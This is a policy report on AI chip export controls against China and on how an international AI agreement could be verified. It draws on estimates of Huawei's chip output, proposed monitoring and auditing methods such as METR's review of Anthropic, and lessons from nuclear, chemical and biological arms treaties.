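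Epoch AI works backwards from what Huawei produces. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI then estimated how many chips each source of memory could support in 2026:

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese memory with lower bandwidth | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
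| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of Huawei's output would thus depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. The exact mix is uncertain, but the total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile in 2026. A control can look ineffective while a stockpile lasts and take effect only once it runs out.

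The US government also lacks a reliable count of the chips China uses, including those it rents abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs something like banks' identity checks on customers to enforce its existing rules.

The proposed Chip Security Act would address part of this problem by requiring a way to check that exported chips have not gone to prohibited destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it was one of three chip-security bills being considered in November for the Senate's annual defence bill, and negotiators expected to release the final text in December.

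The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among inspections, statements by companies and signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

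*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points to a serious weakness in the act's March version, which calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice. A smuggler could therefore borrow chips to fill the racks before a scheduled visit. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement, and because the rule would apply to chips as companies export or transfer them, it would do little about chips already in China.

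### Did the controls slow China or spur substitutes?

Horowitz and Kahn object that AI has no counterpart to enriched uranium. Their objection concerns excludability, or whether suppliers can keep an input from everyone else. In AI Frontiers, they call the dominance of a few chip companies temporary and expect export controls to encourage substitutes. In their view, controls give a country limited time, and what matters is how it uses that time.

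Researchers in compute governance, which seeks to regulate AI through its hardware, disagree about how well computing power can be controlled. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think people can be denied access to it because chips are physical and a few companies control their production. They also consider it detectable and easy to measure.

The best evidence so far suggests that the window will last longer than Horowitz and Kahn's word "temporary" implies. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Without them, SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does. Huawei will produce less than 4% of Nvidia's compute in 2026. If it used only Chinese HBM, its share could stay around 1% through 2028.

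Some claims about how well the controls work are exaggerated, however. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, by which a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be nearly four times what Nvidia makes this year.

Satellite images also show China's gap in computing power. For *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought images of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia and estimated its power from the type, size and number of cooling units. They took blurred fan blades and what looked like water vapour as signs that buildings were running. They could not see the chips, so they inferred which chip models were installed from Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and installation.

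The central estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Of the other Chinese sites studied, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Still, 7% of such a large site is a lot of compute. At 40% use, 81,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10^26 operations in about 36 days, or about 80 days on the low estimate. Huawei's less mature software would probably make the run slower, and the site may also serve many customers who don't want to train a frontier model. But if Anthropic can advance the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, chip controls have not put a run of that size out of China's reach.

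This helps explain why the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public closed models, even though Huawei makes roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. Chinese developers can also use Nvidia chips that they bought, rented or smuggled, and they can learn from American models through distillation. A shortage of chips probably limits their best model less than it limits how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei cannot spare chips for export, which is one sign of the shortage.

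There is also evidence that Chinese chips are replacing foreign ones. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham treats that claim as worth a detailed technical check. Huawei also designed one version of its Ascend 950 around lower-bandwidth memory that Chinese factories could supply, and assigned it the part of the work that slow memory affects least.

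It is harder to say how much of this the controls caused. China had been developing its own chips for years before the AI boom, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend and Kunpeng progress shows how China is rebuilding an AI* describes a domestic market under growing official pressure to buy local products. American restrictions gave reluctant customers another reason to buy them. Without the restrictions, many would have preferred Nvidia, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

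The strongest argument for selling China some chips is that keeping developers on Nvidia leaves Huawei with fewer people to find and report faults in its software. But the sales add compute immediately, while any delay to Huawei's software is uncertain and may be short if Beijing keeps pressing companies to buy local chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of chips under licence in one quarter. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, roughly enough for another Horinger.

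On balance, the controls have slowed the growth of China's compute, and substitutes have not yet made up the difference. The memory controls are likely to weaken first. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. By then the performance of each chip will increasingly limit Huawei, and that performance depends on the restrictions on lithography machines.

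## Could compliance with an AI agreement be verified?

Unlike an export control, an agreement needs the rival's consent, and each side will want evidence that the other is keeping its word. Verification means gathering and judging this evidence. For AI, much of the evidence would have to come from inside data centres, where companies and armed forces keep some of their most valuable secrets.

### Why monitoring can block a deal

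The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. If inspectors need to see more than the host country can safely show, the two countries will not reach a deal, even if both would prefer a limit to an arms race.

Daley applies this argument to AI and notes that the problem is worst when a country can't learn enough from outside and must send inspectors into sites where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side. Vaynman's later work with Volpe on distinguishability and integration explains why some technologies create this situation more often than others.

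In the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were only four inspections a year apart. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but could not always tell it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. It was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three. Each visit would reassure the Americans but also give them an opportunity to spy.

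Each government had to decide how much doubt it could accept, and neither number of inspections, three or seven, came from seismology. Suppose the instruments left 50 tremors unexplained in a year, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 6% chance of reaching the test, and seven would have a 14% chance. Real inspectors would choose more carefully, but either number would still leave a lot of doubt. The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

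### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley uses an imagined agreement between the United States and China to illustrate how the same problem would arise with AI. The agreement would forbid any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on certain chips, unless the country declared the run in advance and allowed monitoring.

The agreement is meant to warn each side about what the other is building, so that neither has to prepare for the worst. It would not cap anyone's capabilities, and so resembles the confidence-building measures that Fujimoto and Benz describe, which reduce risk through transparency rather than agreed limits. Daley assumes that both countries want such warnings, but a country that expected a short lead to become permanent would rather keep its work secret from its rival.

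To check a declaration, inspectors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are, what data passes between them and what program they are running. Most of this evidence would come from companies rather than the governments that signed the agreement. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A secretariat run jointly by the two countries would receive narrow reports on chip use and compare them with chip inventories. If the figures didn't match, the secretariat could request managed access to the site.

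A rival would learn much more from the same information than whether a run was above the threshold, including where a country's bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Even a series of totals may show how often a laboratory runs large experiments, and a pattern of outages may show how reliable a country's chips are. A government also has to consider what its rival could learn from today's data in ten years, with better analysis.

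Violations also have to be detected before the model is finished. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100-class chips 90 days, but 100,000 chips could finish it in 29 days, and the owner could copy the weights within an hour of finishing. If reports came only twice a year, as under New START, a country with 100,000 hidden chips could complete six such runs between reports. Daley therefore wants reports from the chips during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance, which could begin with extra inspections.

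### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley's central claim is that these problems make one another worse. Suppose each laboratory reports its chip use every week. A rival combines the reports with satellite images, power consumption, job advertisements and published papers, and predicts when the laboratory will release its next model. The laboratory's government notices and insists on quarterly reports instead. A 29-day run could now begin and end between two reports, so the rival asks for inspections. Inspections would reveal even more, so the government refuses.

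Better analysis may not break this cycle. The software that helps a monitor spot a forbidden run also helps it learn other things from the same data. The inspected country will therefore assume the worst about what its data reveals, and the monitoring country will still want more access to settle its remaining doubts.

Domestic politics can add to the pressure. Daley cites Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows that technical evidence limits the range of reasonable views about whether monitoring is adequate but does not settle the matter. During the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. Nobody was sure how well this would work, because it depended on the geology, the construction of the cavity and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents stressed the assumptions that made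 cheating easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of being caught.

An AI agreement would face similar arguments, some of them sound. A country might split a training run across several companies, or use better algorithms to get a dangerous model from a run below the threshold. But no agreement will pass if opponents can treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that it is worthless.

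Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring so that it can separate whether a country is complying from all other information. Experts would specify in advance what each method could reveal and test how much other information someone could learn by combining many answers. The inspected country could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on, so it would not have to trust inspectors to ignore what they saw.

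Under New START, covers hid the details of reentry vehicles, but inspectors could still see and count the covered shapes. Nobody can watch a chip perform operations, so inspectors checking an AI agreement would need a device to count them, and both countries would have to trust that device.

It is unknown whether filterability can work at this level. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that the approach would hold up against a state. Filterability also can't restrict what intelligence agencies learn by other means, and Daley hopes only to slow the cycle.

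To address the disputes about adequacy, Daley suggests that the two countries test the methods together before they start bargaining. A panel that both trusted could keep sensitive details secret and publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI would change too much in that time, so Daley proposes short cycles of testing that could begin unofficially.

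### What technical methods could establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that a declared model was trained as its developer says, and that it has the properties the agreement requires. They must also confirm that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The study covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, and proposes six "layers" of evidence:

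| Layer | Evidence it could give | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | A log of what the chip did | The manufacturer may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the links between chips | Data traffic to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | A site's total activity, to compare with the declared total | Analysis probably needs a separate cluster that both sides trust |
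| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacked systems | Hostile, and hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, which would make cheating very risky. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation and all six were fully independent, a violation would escape them all one time in 64. But some layers could fail together. For example, a government that staffed a secret project with a few loyal people would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. The true chance of escape is probably higher than one in 64, though still much lower than with any single layer.

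Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and records which data it used between them. An inspector chooses an interval, reruns the training from the earlier copy, and checks that the result matches the later one. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, repeating 60 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of including at least one falsified interval. The work would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Researchers still need tests that detect data and code designed to fool this kind of check.

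Operators could help rule out undeclared work by accounting for their chips' time. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 2.9 million chip-days, where one chip-day is one chip working for a day. A site with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days in 90 days. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for more than 6.1 million of these, too few remain for a secret run. But inspectors would also have to add up the unexplained time across the whole country. If five such sites each left 20% of their time unexplained, the total would be 9 million chip-days, enough for three runs.

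Classifying computing work from outside signs, such as power use and network traffic, would be less intrusive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an experiment in which a classifier identified AI training with 95% accuracy. But the experiment took place in a cooperative setting, and nobody has systematically tested classifiers against operators who disguise their work.

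Even honest operators would trigger false alerts. If one job in 100 is a large training run, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of large training runs and 95% of other jobs, about five in six alerts will be false. Each false alert could lead to another request for access.

Scher and Thiergart prefer a physical restriction. Inspectors could divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a chatbot's text answers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need to visit and monitor the site, but they would not need to see any code.

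Following chips from the factory may be easier than searching for the secret buildings that house them. One way to confirm a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server, because no signal can travel faster than light. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But if someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place.

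A country could also split a training run across many small sites. Seven sites with 5,000 chips each could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days if the slow connections between them caused no delay. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and one such project exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. Kimi K3 has 280 times as many parameters as the largest of these models, so these projects fall far short of proving that a frontier model could be trained in secret. But Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

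**Checking the model itself.** A country testing another's model needs to know it has been given the right one, and the owner needs to know the testers can't copy it. Some chips have a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. According to Ansari, the version on Nvidia's H100 did not yet work across several chips, so a model as large as K3 would not fit.

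Anthropic is working on a mathematical alternative called FlashProve. With this prototype, a company commits to a particular model and then proves that this model produced a given answer (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). The proofs add 70 to 95 times the cost of the answer, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A company could reduce this by proving only a random sample of its answers. Proving one in 1,000 would add about 7% to 10% to its computing costs.

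Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. They could show that the model serving customers is the one inspectors tested, but not that the model is safe or that the company has no stronger model in use internally.

### How ready the methods are

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related methods by how close they are to use. The table gives the main ones for monitoring and verification:

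| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, trade data, physical inspections |
| Needs engineering | Chip registries, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Counters built into chips, proof of how a model was trained, secure processors that watch a chip's work |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve them |

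The methods that a treaty would need most are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop built-in counters, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work started now, the counters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China may have its own advanced lithography machines, which Epoch AI expects after 2030. In that case, a few Western-aligned suppliers could no longer ensure that every advanced chip had a counter.

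A state with a specialised laboratory could probably open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. Ansari therefore thinks chips do not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that an inspector can find later. A backdoor added at the design stage or in the factory is more worrying, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

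Physical access can replace some of the missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart also think that one type of secure processor could be ready for testing in under two years and then added to existing chips. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new hardware. The delay therefore depends partly on how much intrusion governments will accept, because those that allow less must wait longer for devices that protect their secrets.

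Nuclear history gives some reason to think states might accept a good deal of verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the strongest systems for verifying missile limits, nuclear test bans and nuclear non-proliferation had no known major failures. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which is arguably more sensitive than the location of a data centre. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting large-scale AI development would be no more than states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation.

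This record is encouraging but limited, because it contains only a few known attempts at serious cheating and would not show violations that nobody discovered. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. Nuclear inspectors concentrated on sites that countries declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Governments then gave inspectors much stronger powers.

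Baker also found that all the strongest systems grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that governments can expand quickly if they become more worried. The risk is that with AI there may not be time to correct a failure. Iraq's programme took years, and inspectors could dismantle its equipment afterwards, but nobody can take back a model that has spread.

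### Auditors inside the companies

Governments could also rely on people who already have access to AI companies. Ansari describes a four-level scale that Brundage and colleagues devised for AI audits. At the highest level, auditors would make short-notice visits, take sample chips apart and watch continuously for deception. Brundage and colleagues do not consider this feasible yet. Current audits depend much more on the company's cooperation.

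METR carried out one of the most extensive outside reviews of an AI company so far. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself.

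METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. An agreement that measured only training compute could therefore have missed the speed-up.

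The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's staff were also not unanimous. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but its summary did not limit this to well-specified tasks.

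METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report did reveal things that outsiders could not have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version, in which Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

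This mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had also criticised the company in a May review (METR, 2026), which judged that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

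METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Outsiders see only the public launch, which may come much later or never. An inspector would need the internal release date to enforce a waiting period like the one Dario Amodei has proposed.

But readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where redactions affected them, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports.

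Anthropic's reason is credible. If some of the evidence showed how the company had sped up its research, publishing it could have helped competitors, including those in China, do the same. The arrangement was in effect an early attempt at what Daley proposes, since anyone could read the conclusion while the secrets stayed confidential. Its weakness is that the company being assessed decided what counted as a secret. Under an international agreement, a neutral body could make that decision, using rules both sides had accepted beforehand.

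A treaty would also need auditors who could cope with a company or government trying to deceive them. METR worked from records and interviews that Anthropic provided, so it would have struggled to discover a project that the company had left out. It also depends on the goodwill of the five AI companies it has worked with, which have given it access to their models and free use of them for its research. None of this suggests that its findings were biased, but Chinese and American officials would have little reason to trust an auditor from the other country that worked on these terms.

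Governments have also had trouble getting the evidence. In Britain, a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company declined on 4 December. Byrne (2026) replied for the committee the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepts that Anthropic may have good reasons not to publish the material, but argues that these do not prevent the company from showing it privately to a committee that has to judge the risks.

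## Which parts of existing arms treaties can be reused for AI?

Inspectors already visit private chemical plants that have trade secrets to protect, and they check nuclear fuel in countries that distrust each other. An AI agreement could borrow from both practices. Wasil and colleagues compared five security arrangements and concluded that inspection powers were vital to the nuclear and chemical ones, while the lack of such powers undermined the ban on biological weapons. The table below covers those three cases and adds two treaties on conventional arms.

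| Treaty | What it limits | Method of checking | A documented failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Which countries may have nuclear weapons | Inspectors account for nuclear material | Iraq's secret programme, found in 1991 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any toxic chemical meant as a weapon | Inspectors visit military and industrial sites | Syria's attacks after it joined in 2013 |
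| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germs and toxins held without a peaceful purpose | Members report on themselves | The Soviet programme, 1973 to 1991 |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 1990 | Five types of heavy weapon | Data exchanges and inspections | Russia's suspension in 2007 |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Exports of conventional arms | Exporting governments assess their own sales | Sales to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen |

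### Nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a bargain between two groups of countries. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons, because they tested one before 1967, but they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they kept the right to nuclear power and other peaceful uses.

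Each plant keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and its government reports the totals to the IAEA. The agency's inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to detect movements between visits. Small measurement errors matter at large plants. If a plant processes 800 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, 8 kg could go missing within the margin of error, and the agency considers that enough for a bomb.

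Accurate accounts of declared nuclear material did not stop Iraq from running a secret weapons programme. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections, but the IAEA mostly checked the material and buildings that Iraq had declared. The agency had legal authority to look further but seldom used it. Its inspectors uncovered the programme only in 1991, after the Gulf War. Some of the work had gone on in buildings next to ones under inspection, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*.

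*Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* describes the five-year review that followed, which ended in 1997 with a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. Countries that adopt it must also declare uranium mines, relevant research and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to test for traces of nuclear material.

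The IAEA's Additional Protocol is voluntary. FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, counted 136 of the agency's 172 member states that had the protocol in force in early 2021. Even wide inspection rights work best when somebody tells inspectors where to look. For example, an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002.

Nuclear accounting transfers best to AI chips, because inspectors could track how chips' time is used much as they track uranium. Iraq's example suggests that an AI agreement should include wider rights from the start, such as access to chipmakers' sales records and short-notice visits to undeclared buildings. Otherwise a country could open one hall of a data centre to inspectors and train a forbidden model in the next. AI has no good equivalent of the surface wipes that detect uranium. Uranium particles can stay in a building for years, but a training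 run leaves little behind once the owner removes the chips and deletes the records.

The NPT's bargain is harder to copy. Hatz describes a proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues for an "NPT+", which would allow advanced AI to spread in a limited way, set norms for its use and share its benefits. Under the NPT, countries could have nuclear power without getting bombs, because reactor fuel is usually not enriched enough for a weapon. With AI, the most useful models are often also the most dangerous. Countries that gave up developing frontier models could get access to hosted ones instead, but their supplier could cut them off, as the United States did to foreign users of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

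Some of the NPT's legal design would be easier to reuse. The treaty left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. A draft AI treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also leaves technical details to later agreements. That would make the methods easier to update as AI changes, but it also postpones some of the hardest bargaining, so governments might sign the treaty and then fail to agree on inspections.

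An AI treaty would also need rules for leaving. NPT members can withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes four months' notice for a treaty that caps training compute, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. The notice would give members time to respond if a country outside the treaty started to catch up.

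A notice period would also give members warning that another member plans to leave. A country that already had enough chips could finish a large training run within a month of leaving, so the other members would need most of that warning before it left.

Finke also examined how several arms and environmental treaties end, and found that none sets criteria for ending the whole agreement. Such criteria matter more for AI, because a cap kept after it was no longer needed could deprive the world of large benefits. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely go further.

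### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans every toxic chemical, and the ingredients for making it, unless the holder has a permitted purpose and the type and quantity match that purpose. This rule, known as the general-purpose criterion, applies even to chemicals that are not on the convention's lists. Chlorine is unlisted, and a waterworks may store it, but nobody may use it as a weapon. The criterion also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned people in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was already illegal as a weapon, although the convention's members did not list that family of chemicals until afterwards.

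The lists, called schedules, have a narrower job. Together with thresholds for quantity, they determine which sites must report and admit inspectors. The main thresholds are:

| Schedule | Example | Yearly amount that requires a declaration | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: few uses except as weapons | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 g for research or medicine | 100 g |
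| 2: some industrial uses | Thiodiglycol, for inks or mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| 3: large industrial uses | Phosgene, for plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. The American Chemical Society reports that the OPCW made over 5,500 inspections between April 1997 and June 2014, or about 320 a year. By then, inspectors had visited more than 2,000 of over 5,000 declared industrial sites. These routine visits are cooperative and confirm what the site has declared.

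An OPCW member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at short notice, and the accused country cannot refuse. The 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires a three-quarters majority (31 votes). The accused country may protect secrets through managed access, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

This combination would suit AI companies. A company could refuse to show inspectors its training code, for example, but would then have to offer other evidence that a training run was permitted. When METR reviewed Anthropic in 2026, the company could refuse individual requests. Under a rule like the convention's, it would have had to find a substitute each time it refused.

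No member requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 24 years, although the OPCW completed a trial one in the United States in 2001. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the early years without requesting an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after a chemical attack in Douma.

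Governments may be reluctant to request an inspection because they might have to reveal what their spies know, and because an inspection that finds nothing helps the accused. The accused can also retaliate with a request of its own. The threat of an inspection may still deter cheating, but AI negotiators should not rely on a procedure that governments hesitate to use. Random visits would keep inspectors in practice without accusing anyone.

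Syria is the convention's clearest failure. In 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Members suspended Syria's rights in the organisation in April 2021, four years after the attacks, while Russia protected Syria with vetoes in the UN Security Council.

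The organisation handles less serious problems better. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that the organisation successfully managed a range of cases in which members fell short of their obligations, using measures such as informal clarification and technical help. An AI body could do the same for a company that filed a faulty report. But the United States and China can both veto Security Council decisions, so an AI agreement could not depend on the council to punish either country.

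The most useful lesson from the chemical schedules is to separate what is forbidden from what triggers an inspection. A compute threshold could determine which developers must report, while a broader rule banned certain purposes for models of any size. Developers then could not escape the ban by staying just below the threshold. However, quantity is weaker evidence of purpose in AI than in chemistry. A tonne of sarin could not be meant for medical use, but a model that can break into networks may be intended to defend them.

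AI thresholds would also need to be revised much faster. The Novichok listing took effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about 56 in that time.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. Whether it allows someone to hold a germ or toxin depends on the purpose, but it has no inspectors. Members must ban biological weapons in their own law, and since 1987 they have been supposed to exchange yearly reports on subjects such as research laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. The treaty's support office opened only in 2006, with three staff.

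The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention while running the largest known biological weapons programme. The programme, Biopreparat, employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox, some of it for delivery by intercontinental missile. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. American officials suspected a violation, but they had no right to inspect the site, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any complaint to the Security Council. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after two of its senior scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

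This history is a reason not to rely heavily on whistleblowers, one of Baker and colleagues' six layers of evidence for AI. Biopreparat kept its secret for 16 years despite its enormous staff, and a hidden AI project would need far fewer people. Soviet scientists faced severe punishment for talking, whereas employees of American AI companies have more freedom to speak, so whistleblowing would probably work better in some countries than in others.

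In 1991 members asked a group of experts to look for ways to verify the ban on biological weapons, and later negotiations produced a draft protocol. The United States rejected it in 2001 for two reasons. Ambassador Donald Mahley said it would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", and American officials worried that inspections would expose companies' proprietary information. Daley expects the same problem with AI, that verification would be too weak to catch violators yet too intrusive for companies that comply.

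Fujimoto and Benz call the Biological Weapons Convention a compelling parallel to the difficulty of verifying limits on military AI, and warn that agreements without credible verification may provide little security. Biological weapons were also easier to give up than AI would be. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that chemical and biological weapons are unreliable and hard to control, and that armed forces can use conventional weapons for most of the same objectives. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969.

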